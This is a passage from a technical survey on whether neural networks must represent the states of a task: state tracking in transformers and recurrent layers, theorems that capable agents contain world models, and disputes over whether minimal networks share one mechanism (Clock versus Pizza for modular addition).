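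Transformers handle both parts easily. An attention head can implement a memory unit by looking up the most recent write, and a counter by averaging over all positions. The length of the chain depends on the automaton and not on the input, so Liu and colleagues conclude that a transformer can simulate any solvable automaton with a number of layers that doesn't grow with the input. However, for an automaton with m states, the number of layers grows as m² log m and the width grows exponentially or faster, and the theorem gives no procedure for finding the chain. Some automata have far shallower solutions. Liu and colleagues found a two-layer design for a walker on a line of cells with a wall at each end, and it works for any number of cells.

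The simplest automaton that isn't solvable tracks a ball under one of five cups, where each symbol can shuffle the cups in any way. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and precision that grows as log n can't track the ball at every input length n unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth can grow as log n. Most experts think the two classes differ.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves a version for a single network that must work at every length. If the two classes differ, transformers with simplified attention and precision that grows as log n can track all solvable automata and no others. With fixed precision, standard transformers can track far fewer, and under some ways of rounding they can track only automata that never return to a state they have left.

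### What a correct transformer must still contain

If the task is to give the automaton's final state, the activations that produce a correct network's output must encode that state. But the network need not represent the states after shorter prefixes at any layer or position.

Many experiments require the network to output the state after every symbol, so each state must appear at its own position by the last layer. But the network may not use that state to compute later ones. In the tree, the network computes the state at position 8 without using the state at position 7.

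The argument about recurrent networks also applies to transformers, but it is uninformative there. A transformer's later answers depend on the prefix through the internal values at all earlier positions, so those values must differ between prefixes that are not equivalent. But those values include the tokens themselves, so they differ between any two different prefixes, even in an untrained network.

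### Two algorithms for tracking permutations

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs predicted more than 99% of states correctly on new sequences, including for shuffles of five objects. But training was unstable, and they don't claim that the trained networks work like their constructions.

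Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined the internals of such networks in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. They trained language models, mostly Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. After each permutation, the model had to give the current order of the objects. The three-object task is closely related to checking divisibility by three, because reading a 0 swaps the remainders 1 and 2, and reading a 1 swaps 0 and 1.

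The study compared four possible algorithms: working step by step, a fixed-depth method, a tree, and a tree combined with a separate parity calculation. A permutation is even or odd depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, so a network can find the parity of the final order by counting the odd permutations. It then uses the tree to work out which order of that parity is the right one.

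To tell these apart, they changed the first permutation of a sequence, then restored the original internal values at one layer for every position up to a chosen point. The number of positions they had to restore to recover the original answer would grow by one per layer if the model worked step by step, and would double per layer if it worked in a tree. It roughly doubled in all the models they describe, and the accuracy of probes for the final state also rose roughly exponentially with depth.

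In some models, a probe could also read the parity from early layers. When Li and colleagues restored values only after those layers, the model recovered part of the original answer but kept the wrong parity. These models had attention heads that attended mainly to odd permutations. On the three-object task, one head gave odd permutations significantly more attention at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the plain-tree model exceeded 4%.

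Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step tracking. Pythia-160M has only 12 layers, so it couldn't have tracked most of a 100-permutation sequence step by step. It's more surprising that they didn't find the fixed-depth method for three objects, which counts modulo 2 and modulo 3 as in the divisibility example. They also caution that a model could pass all their tests without running exactly the algorithm they describe.

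The order of the training data alone could determine which of the two algorithms a model learned. Architecture and starting weights mattered a lot, but model size had little effect. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models usually learned the plain tree if they had already trained on text and the parity version if they had not. Training a model on parity first pushed it towards the parity version, while training it first on artificial documents with recurring topics led to the plain tree.

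### When a network tracks only part of the state

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found that transformers often track only part of the state. On a task whose 12 states are the even permutations of four objects, a four-layer transformer identified which of three sets of four states contained the current state 99.96% of the time. It identified the exact state only 24.98% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing within the correct set. In one run on a task with all 24 permutations of four objects, a transformer was reliable for only the first nine symbols after five million training updates.

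Recurrent networks in the same study went through partial solutions that Zhang and Li did not find in standard transformers. A network that tracks only the ball that starts under the first cup can update the ball's position one shuffle at a time. But it can't combine summaries of two halves of the sequence, because the second summary covers only where a ball under the first cup would go, and the ball may be under a different cup by then. A network can track parity either way, since the parities of the two halves add to give the parity of the whole sequence.

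The transformers' partial solutions could all be combined in this way, which fits the tree account, though Zhang and Li don't claim that the architecture rules out other kinds. The recurrent networks often went on to track the full state. On the even permutations of five objects, all six runs first narrowed the state down to three possibilities and then became nearly exact, although one later got worse. At the three-possibility stage, copying the hidden state's components along a few directions from one sequence into another made the predictions follow the first sequence's group of three for the next 50 symbols, at least 90% of the time.

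### Language models and boxes

There is also evidence against step-by-step tracking in larger models trained on ordinary text. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B and two other models stories in which someone puts objects into boxes, moves them and takes them out, then asked what was in one of the boxes.

At the last token before the answer, probes predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether a mentioned object was in the box in question. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in scored below 30%, where chance is about 12%. If the model applied the changes one after another, the box's earlier contents would show up in earlier layers, but they did not. The model seems to gather the relevant facts in parallel once it knows which box the question is about. The probes were linear, so they could have missed a record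 of all the boxes in another format.

The models handle removal by marking the object in a way that makes them less likely to name it, whichever box the question is about. Tang and colleagues predicted that this would cause errors, then confirmed that it does. They suspect that the models differ from those of Li and colleagues because the stories name each object outright, which lets a model look it up. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) makes a similar point, that transformers can often turn state tracking into retrieval from the context.

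### Recurrent layers that can track state

Some recent language models replace part of their attention with linear recurrent layers, which multiply the hidden state by a matrix at each step and are quick to train as a result. A layer could track parity by storing one number and multiplying it by −1 whenever it reads a 1. This requires a matrix with a negative eigenvalue (eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions). *M²RNN* (2026) credits this result to Grazzi and colleagues.

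One such layer, Gated DeltaNet, multiplies its state along one chosen direction by 1 − β. Researchers have raised the upper limit of β from 1 to 2, and at β = 2 the layer reverses the state along that direction. If the direction is the difference between two stored values, reversing it swaps them, so the layer can track shuffles one swap at a time.

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports that only a network with the extended range reliably learned to track shuffled variables in Python sessions. A single head in that network consistently set β to 2. This is good evidence for the swapping mechanism, but it would be stronger with an intervention on that head.

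Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model with extended Gated DeltaNet layers. The hybrid model matched the original's accuracy on a general knowledge benchmark with 49% less training text. But when *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested both models on sequences that swap variables, neither did better than chance at any length. The new layers made step-by-step tracking possible, but ordinary training apparently didn't teach the hybrid to do it on this task.

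### Would demanding robustness bring the steps back?

Shortcuts often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so someone might argue that a network that is right on every input must run the automaton step by step. Experiments give this argument decent support. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to compute parity on strings in which about half the bits were ones, and accuracy fell as that share changed. This makes sense if the transformers count the ones, because a random string of 100 bits almost always has between 35 and 65 ones, so the feedforward part is rarely trained on any other count. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer strings, while a recurrent network remained perfectly accurate in both tests.

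The experiments in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* support the same conclusion. Networks were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 variable assignments and tested on up to 64,000. Those with Gated DeltaNet layers were almost perfect at the longer lengths, except when the sequences included swaps. Transformers got worse beyond the training lengths even on the easiest level, and they never fully learned the swaps. The networks without negative eigenvalues also succeeded at repeatedly adding to a variable modulo some number. This doesn't necessarily contradict the parity result, which assumes exact arithmetic. The paper proves that rounding can make some tasks of this kind possible.

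These comparisons change the architecture, however, and a recurrent network goes through a sequence of states whether or not it has to be robust. The counting solution to parity is correct for every string if its precision and feedforward part are adequate, so requiring robustness alone can't rule it out. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that two fixed-precision transformers that agree on all inputs up to a certain length also agree on all longer ones. Enough testing can therefore determine which function such a network computes, but not the steps it uses to compute it.

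Some mechanisms are more robust than others. Li and colleagues' plain tree usually handled longer sequences better than the version with parity, although neither works step by step. Which kind of mechanism is more robust can also depend on the task. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* that networks that needed both of their attention layers did better on longer inputs when sorting numbers, but worse when finding the smallest number.

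If the usual conjecture holds, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve the five-cup problem correctly at every length in a single pass. It needs more computation as the input grows, but a deeper tree could provide this with about one extra round each time the length doubles.

Liu and colleagues got transformers to work step by step. They trained them to write out each state and biased their attention towards recent tokens. These transformers were as robust as the recurrent network. If each new state depends only on the last written state and the next symbol, the argument about recurrent networks applies to the written states.

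## What any capable agent must represent

A recurrent network of any size that solves a regular task must distinguish certain prefixes, so this result applies to large networks without the transfer premise. Similar theorems exist for agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach goals. Their only assumption is that the agent performs well, and their conclusion is that it must contain a model of its surroundings.

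### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) contains the oldest of these theorems. A system's state and a regulator's action together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the outcome's entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action when the system is in the same state.

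To see why, suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes causes outcome A and sometimes outcome B. It could lower the entropy by always causing whichever of the two is more common overall, so it isn't optimal. An optimal regulator's actions in a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, but called them unnecessarily complex.

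Most of the criticism concerns the word "model". Suppose an open valve keeps a boiler safe whatever state the boiler is in. A valve that has rusted open is then a perfect regulator, and it counts as a model of the boiler by this definition because its action is a constant function of the boiler's state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof gives the regulator the system's state as an input, so a regulator that only copies its input would also count. Even with that repaired, the theorem shows only that the regulator acts as if it had first worked out the state. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the result correct but trivial.

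Wentworth's own version is more demanding. The regulator receives some information, stores part of it, and only later finds out which of many games it has to play. If two early observations imply different probabilities for the system's state, and at least one game calls for different play after each, an optimal regulator must store something different in the two cases. This is the argument about prefixes in recurrent networks, with games in place of continuations. If the regulator also stores as little as possible, its memory corresponds exactly to the probabilities it should assign to the system's states.

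### Recovering a probability from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also relies on the agent having many possible goals. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. For each state s and action a, there is a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

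A basic goal is to be in a certain state, or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can form sequences, and a full goal may offer several sequences as alternatives. Its depth is the length of the longest one. The agent's policy is a rule that turns the goal and everything that has happened so far into an action. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to depth n,

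agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to a perfect agent.

A light with an unreliable switch is enough to show how the proof works. Pressing the switch when the light is off turns it on with probability 0.7. Pressing it when the light is on always turns it off, and waiting changes nothing. A researcher who doesn't know the 0.7 can find it by giving the agent goals of this form:

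- press now, and then succeed at most k times in ten tries, or
- wait now, and then succeed more than k times in ten tries.

A try means pressing the switch while the light is off, and it succeeds if the light comes on. The light starts on, so the first action isn't a try. The agent can't influence how many tries succeed, so its first action is in effect a bet.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
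|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | wait |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | wait |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | press |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | press |

The researcher raises k from 0 and notes the first value, k\*, at which the agent presses. With N tries, the estimate is (k\* − ½)/N. Here k\* is 7 and N is 10, so the estimate is 0.65. With 100 tries, a perfect agent first presses at k = 70, and the estimate is 0.695. Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers all the transition probabilities without looking inside the agent.

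### How the error depends on competence and depth

If p is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

N tries correspond to a depth of 2N + 1, so ten tries have a depth of 21. The error bound for the light with a perfect agent is 0.145, and the actual error was 0.05.

A less competent agent may switch at the wrong place, but not far from the right one. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving estimates from 0.55 to 0.75. The formula also implies that an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives the same guarantee as a perfect one if its goals are about ten times as deep. For rare transitions, though, the error can be small in absolute terms but large relative to the probability. For example, an agent can treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible and still do very well on goals with ten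 tries.

The assumption about δ is demanding, even though the proof needs it only for N goals per transition, because a realistic agent may fail completely at some of those goals, which makes the bound useless. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on such agents, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For the agents trained longest, on 10,000 random steps, the average error was 0.066 for goals of depth 10 and 0.031 for depth 200 or more.

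These agents chose their actions by planning with an explicit model learned from experience. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can find an explicit model, but it is not evidence about agents without one. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' own models. In 10,000 steps, an agent sees each combination of state and action about 100 times, which leaves a typical error of about 0.03 in estimating a probability of 0.2.

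An agent that only pursues immediate goals reveals much less about its environment. If its goal is to have the light on at the next step, a perfect agent presses the switch, and it would do the same if pressing worked 7% of the time instead of 70%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent put no limits on any single transition probability, though they still show which action is more likely to work.

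### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below ½. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin for its first action could always achieve at least half the best success rate, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

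Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. For the light, the agent could choose between getting r successes in a row and getting one failure on a single try. Three successes have a probability of 0.343, more than the 0.3 probability of a failure, but four have a probability of 0.240. A perfect agent that doesn't randomize therefore changes its choice between r = 3 and r = 4, which implies that p³ ≥ 1 − p ≥ p⁴ and puts p between 0.682 and 0.725.

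His other extension covers agents that can't fully observe the state. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. After its first action, the agent can move at random and will eventually complete all ten tries without noticing. It only needs to know which bet to make at the start. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, a perfect agent wouldn't need to know the hidden probabilities. He also suspects that the theorem could fail if slow progress were penalized.

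*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves several selection theorems, which infer an agent's internal structure from its good performance. The theorems apply even to agents that make random choices. They assume only that regret, the agent's shortfall from the best possible success rate, is low on average, which is more realistic than limiting it for every goal. However, if the average regret is fixed, the error bound no longer shrinks to zero as the goals get deeper.

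An agent can also have low average regret while knowing little about its environment. The average covers every combination of state, action and next state, and in a large environment most of these never occur. Suppose there are 1,000 states and each action can lead to at most five of them. An agent that always bets on "at most k successes" is right about all the impossible transitions, so its average regret is at most 0.5%. But we can learn nothing from its bets about the transitions that do occur. Nayebi's theorem still holds, because an estimate of zero for every transition also has a tiny average error.

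When states are hidden, Nayebi replaces transition probabilities with predictions about future observations. Simple yes-or-no bets show only whether the agent should consider an event more or less likely than not. To recover the probability itself, he offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, then varies the odds. The bet can concern just the next step, so recovering a probability doesn't require deep goals. The goals do have to include something to compare the probability with, and the repeated tries provide this in Richens and colleagues' procedure.

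### What memory must keep apart

Nayebi's theorem about memory gives more information about an agent's internal state. Suppose that two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a 75% chance after one and a 25% chance after the other. An agent with the same memory after both histories has to bet the same way each time. Averaged over the two, it wins half the time, while a perfect agent wins 75% of the time. Its regret, the shortfall as a fraction of the perfect agent's win rate, is one third. An agent with low enough regret on such pairs can't have the same memory for both histories in every pair.

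The memory may also contain any number of distinctions that the bets don't require. Nayebi's proof that two agents' memories match, apart from relabelling, applies only when neither agent keeps unnecessary distinctions and their regret approaches zero. As with finite automata, uniqueness comes from assuming minimality, which good performance alone doesn't guarantee.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that has to work in several environments without being told which one it is in. For example, two buildings might have identical junctions, with the exit to the left in one and to the right in the other. If the agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory at the junction must tend to differ between them. The theorem assumes that good routes in both buildings often pass through the junction, that no action there is good in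 both, and that a wrong turn reduces performance enough.

One bit of memory, "left" or "right", satisfies this theorem, so the agent needn't remember a map. A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues shows that approximate transition probabilities can be recovered from memory. But it assumes most of this conclusion, because the memory must already be good enough to predict how valuable each action is for a set of special goals, and those values are in effect predictions about the next state.

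### The lookup-table test

For the light, someone could replace the agent with a list of eleven entries, one for each k from 0 to 10, with "wait" for 0 to 6 and "press" for 7 to 10. After the first action, this new agent always presses. It does as well as possible on all eleven goals, and the procedure recovers 0.65 from its choices, but no step in the agent predicts what the light will do. Whoever wrote the list had to know roughly how reliable the switch was, and the procedure recovers that knowledge from the list.

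A table would have to be far larger to meet the theorem's full condition, with entries for every goal up to depth 21 and every stage of progress towards it. Cifuentes's formula gives about 2 to the power of 2⁸⁴ goals for this light alone. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* makes the practical objection that real models have limited memory, although an infinite table could imitate an agent. This is a good reason to expect that no real agent is one enormous table, but it depends on a size limit that the theorems don't assume. It also doesn't rule out the eleven-entry list, which covers all the goals the proof uses to estimate this probability.

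Intervening on the agent would reveal the difference. In an agent that stores 0.7 and plans with it, changing the stored number to 0.4 would move the switch from 7 to 4 and also change its choices for other goals. The list has no such number, and changing its entry for 7 to "wait" would raise the estimate to 0.75 without changing any other choice.

The table counts as an agent with a world model under Richens and colleagues' definition, which is any approximation of the transition probabilities with a bounded error. They state that their theorem proves that such a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. "Contain" is therefore a better word than "need", which the conference version used in its title, *General agents need world models*. The theorem shows that a capable agent contains the information, but not that it contains a mechanism for predicting what will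 happen and choosing accordingly.

They also criticize intervention as a test. They argue that expecting an agent to adapt sensibly when someone changes its internal model comes close to assuming that it already has a causal model. This objection would be fair against a theorem that took such behaviour as a premise, but it is less convincing against an experiment, because the agent can fail, as the list does.

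Richens and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently capable agent must have a world model in its activations, because its policy depends on them. This holds only for the activations taken together across many goals. When k is 3, the activations need to determine only the answer "wait", which is right for a wide range of probabilities. A probe of a single run could therefore fail to find the 0.7, even in an agent that satisfies the theorem.

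## Whether the smallest networks share one mechanism

The premise that the smallest solution is unique holds for finite automata, and something close to it has been proved for one type of network. But the theorem applies to networks that compute the same function, and a task can usually be solved by many different functions.

### One function, one set of weights

Sussmann (1992), in *Uniqueness of the weights for minimal feedforward nets with a given input-output map*, studied networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. Tanh is a smooth version of a threshold, rising from −1 to 1. Such a network computes

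f(x) = c + v₁ tanh(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₙ tanh(wₙ·x + bₙ)

A network of this kind is irreducible if every unit affects the output, no unit is constant, and no two units compute the same thing apart from a sign. Sussmann proved that an irreducible network is the smallest for its function, and that any two irreducible networks for the same function have the same weights, apart from the order of the units and some signs. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. With ten hidden units, reordering the units and flipping signs gives about 3.7 billion equivalent settings of the weights, which all compute the answer by the same steps.

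Tanh units with different weights are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them is constant unless every coefficient is zero. If two networks compute the same function, their difference is a sum that is zero everywhere, so every unit in one network must cancel against a unit in the other.

ReLU units don't have this property, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x for every x. Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, came across a consequence while training one network to generate the weights of another. The task was to add up the absolute values of 16 numbers. They expected networks to use |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes 2n units for n numbers. The most common solution instead approximated a formula that needs only n + 1:

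|x₁| + … + |xₙ| = 2·ReLU(x₁) + … + 2·ReLU(xₙ) − (x₁ + … + xₙ)

One extra unit supplies the last term, as ReLU(c − x₁ − … − xₙ) − c with a large constant c. For the numbers 3 and −2 with c = 10, the full sum is 6 + 9 − 10 = 5.

No such network with n units can do this exactly. It would need one unit for each input's change of sign, which would use all n, and its output would then stay flat as an input varied on one side of zero. The minimum is therefore n + 1, but another network of that size also works. It doubles the sizes of the negative numbers and adds the plain sum, which gives 4 + (11 − 10) = 5. Reordering or rescaling the units can't turn one network into the other, although many people would call them the same trick.

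### Why a task leaves more room

A task fixes the outputs only for certain inputs. XOR has four, the corners of a square, and a network may do anything elsewhere. These two tanh networks both output approximately 2 when exactly one bit is 1 and approximately 0 otherwise:

A = tanh(10(x₁ + x₂) − 5) − tanh(10(x₁ + x₂) − 15)
B = 2 + tanh(10(x₁ − x₂) − 5) + tanh(10(x₂ − x₁) − 5)

Network A detects whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are, then subtracts the second result from the first. Network B detects 10 and 01 separately. Both networks are irreducible and have two hidden units, the minimum for XOR. When both inputs are ½, A outputs about 2 and B about 0. They therefore compute different functions, so Sussmann's theorem doesn't require their weights to match.

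The theorem would apply if the task specified the output at every point of the plane. But then it would be about one function, and researchers rarely know what a network should output for every possible input.

### Many descriptions of the same weights

Fixing the weights doesn't determine the mechanism either, as Méloux and colleagues showed with a small XOR network. They limited it to two hidden layers of three units each so that they could search exhaustively.

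They first looked for parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted, and found 85. For each part, they listed the ways to interpret its units as logic gates whose values always followed from one another as the units' activations did. This gave 45,543 interpretations, an average of 535.8 per part. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each one fitted. They found 159 places that passed the interchange test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

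The choice of cut-off is one source of this ambiguity. In the XOR network that counts ones, h₁ can be 0, 1 or 2. A cut-off between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a cut-off between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Only the OR reading works in that network, but both readings may work in a network with spare units.

The totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement because they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. This double counting doesn't affect the finding that both candidate algorithms passed.

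Smaller networks can be interpreted in fewer ways, but small size does not guarantee a single interpretation. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of gate interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates. In a much larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that each worked on their own.

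Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who don't need a unique explanation judge explanations by their use. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do or lets someone control it, and researchers should state which they want. For people who do want a unique explanation, they suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough to single one out.

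The practical standard is reasonable for a single network. It helps less in arguments about larger networks, because two explanations can agree about everything the small network does but make different predictions about a large one. Only experiments on the large network could show which explanation is more useful there.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The longest dispute about uniqueness concerns modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, p is 12, so 7 + 8 = 3. The networks in this dispute aren't minimal, so they test the broader premise that networks trained on the same task share a mechanism.

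Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer did this for p = 113. Their account later got the name Clock. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. With p = 12, each step is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. As points on the circle, they are

7 → (cos 210°, sin 210°) = (−0.87, −0.50)
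8 → (cos 240°, sin 240°) = (−0.50, −0.87)

The network can't add the angles directly, because it has only the coordinates. It uses the standard identities

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0
sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90°, the position of 3. Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(30°·(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer. Ganesan's five-parameter adder scores its digits the same way.

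The identities require multiplying a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues studied transformers with p = 59 and attention held constant, and found a different algorithm, which they named Pizza. It uses the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle.

| Pair | Correct answer | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
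|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 45° | 0.97 |
| 7 and 8 | 3 | 225° | 0.97 |
| 0 and 3 | 3 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 5 and 10 | 3 | 225° | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |

All the pairs that add up to 3 have midpoints on a single line through the centre. The network therefore has to treat opposite directions alike, and it can do so with absolute values. For a midpoint (x, y) at distance r and angle θ,

|x| − |y| ≈ r cos 2θ
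(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ r sin 2θ

Doubling the angle turns both 45° and 225° into 90°, which is the position of 3. An absolute value takes just two ReLU units. Zhong and colleagues give these formulas as a simplified version of what their networks did.

The score for c is now multiplied by r, so it depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 1 and 7, which are opposite, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and gives no information about the answer. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite. The networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle might be neighbours on another.

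Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle in each network's embeddings. The Pizza network's overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and its accuracy was zero for pairs of numbers certain distances apart. The Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on that distance. With three circles, the Pizza network reached 91.4% and the Clock network 100%.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually from constant to fully learned. More learned attention favoured Clock. Wider layers favoured Pizza, so wider networks needed more learned attention before they switched to Clock. They suggest that extra width helps the other layers more than it helps attention. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues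 didn't analyse in detail.

### One scheme or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues base the more abstract algorithm behind Clock and Pizza on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, when p = 12, the answer to 7 + 8 leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3, so it is 0, 3, 6 or 9. It also leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, so it is 3, 7 or 11. The answer is therefore 3, the only number on both lists.

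A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors, so the networks do something similar with approximate groups. Suppose the numbers 0 to 58 are arranged on a circle with 59 places, each number 17 places after the one before. Seven jumps of 17 come to 119, one more than two full turns, so the neighbours of 10 are 3 and 17. A unit that uses this circle is active for a group of neighbouring answers. Numbers have different neighbours on another circle, so a few circles together single out the right answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that, if the circles are random, the number of circles needs to grow only as log p to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones.

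Their evidence covers transformers and feedforward networks with one to four layers. In most cases, they could replace the units' values with simple waves of the predicted form without losing accuracy, which strongly supports the shared scheme. But they accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can compute the waves in very different ways, and compare the circuits to two programs that run the same search using different data structures.

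In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further and argued that Clock doesn't occur in practice. They analysed the inputs to the hidden units in hundreds of trained networks, and in a Pizza and a Clock network that Zhong's team had published. In both published networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these inputs, which formed the disc of midpoints expected under Pizza. In a feedforward network that received the two numbers separately, they instead formed a torus in four dimensions, which becomes the disc when the coordinates for the two numbers are added.

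If this is right, Clock and Pizza, the best-known example of two algorithms for one task, are mostly a single algorithm. The similarity in the hidden layer is good evidence for this, since Clock and Pizza should already differ there. The accompanying theorem is less decisive because it assumes that each unit adds a wave in one number to a wave in the other, which rules out Clock's multiplication. Zhong and colleagues' tests did find large differences between their two networks, so calling the networks the same means treating those differences as details of one mechanism.

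### Combining shuffles of five cups

A similar dispute concerns networks that learn to combine shuffles of five cups. There are 120 possible shuffles, and the network is given two and has to name the one shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in order. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which the network trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and has to learn the rule to get the rest right.

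Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks turn each shuffle into a matrix, multiply the two matrices and find the shuffle whose matrix matches the product. Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. On a 12-hour clock, rotating by 210° and then by 240° is the same as rotating by 90°. For the five cups, the network they examined most closely used two kinds of matrix, a single number (+1 or −1) that gives the shuffle's parity and a 4 × 4 matrix. Together they accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores.

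Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. In their account, a unit checks where one ball ends up. Take a unit that detects whether the ball under cup 5 ends up under cup 1. It adds two values:

| Cup | Value if the first shuffle moves the ball from cup 5 to here | Value if the second shuffle moves the ball from here to cup 1 |
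|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The two values cancel only when both refer to the same cup, which happens exactly when the ball goes from cup 5 to cup 1. A ReLU unit detects only positive totals, so a second unit with the signs reversed detects negative ones. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and finishing cups, determine the whole shuffle.

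Both accounts fit this unit. Its values depend only on where one ball goes, as Stander and colleagues found. Each column also adds up to zero, and any values with these two properties are a weighted sum of entries in the 4 × 4 matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues found.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the units generally had both properties, and that neither account had fully explained how the units work together. They described a circuit that explains this, then tested both their account and the ball-tracking one with compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Their account gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, while the ball-tracking account gave no guarantee for any of them. They claim to understand only about half of the networks, and many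 of the others visibly departed from the circuit, for example by leaving out some of its units.

They also took a network that the ball-tracking account could not describe and repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on it. The effects were in the same direction as before, so those interventions are weak evidence for the account.

The unified circuit also explains why networks learned one kind of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit needs at least 25 units for the common kind and 100 for the rare one. Size therefore seems to influence which circuit a network learns, even when it has room for both.

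### A theorem about brackets

In most of these disputes, researchers compare a few solutions they happened to find. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead proved a theorem that describes a whole family of solutions. The task is to predict the next bracket in a string where brackets of several types must match, up to a maximum nesting depth. After "( { [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "}".

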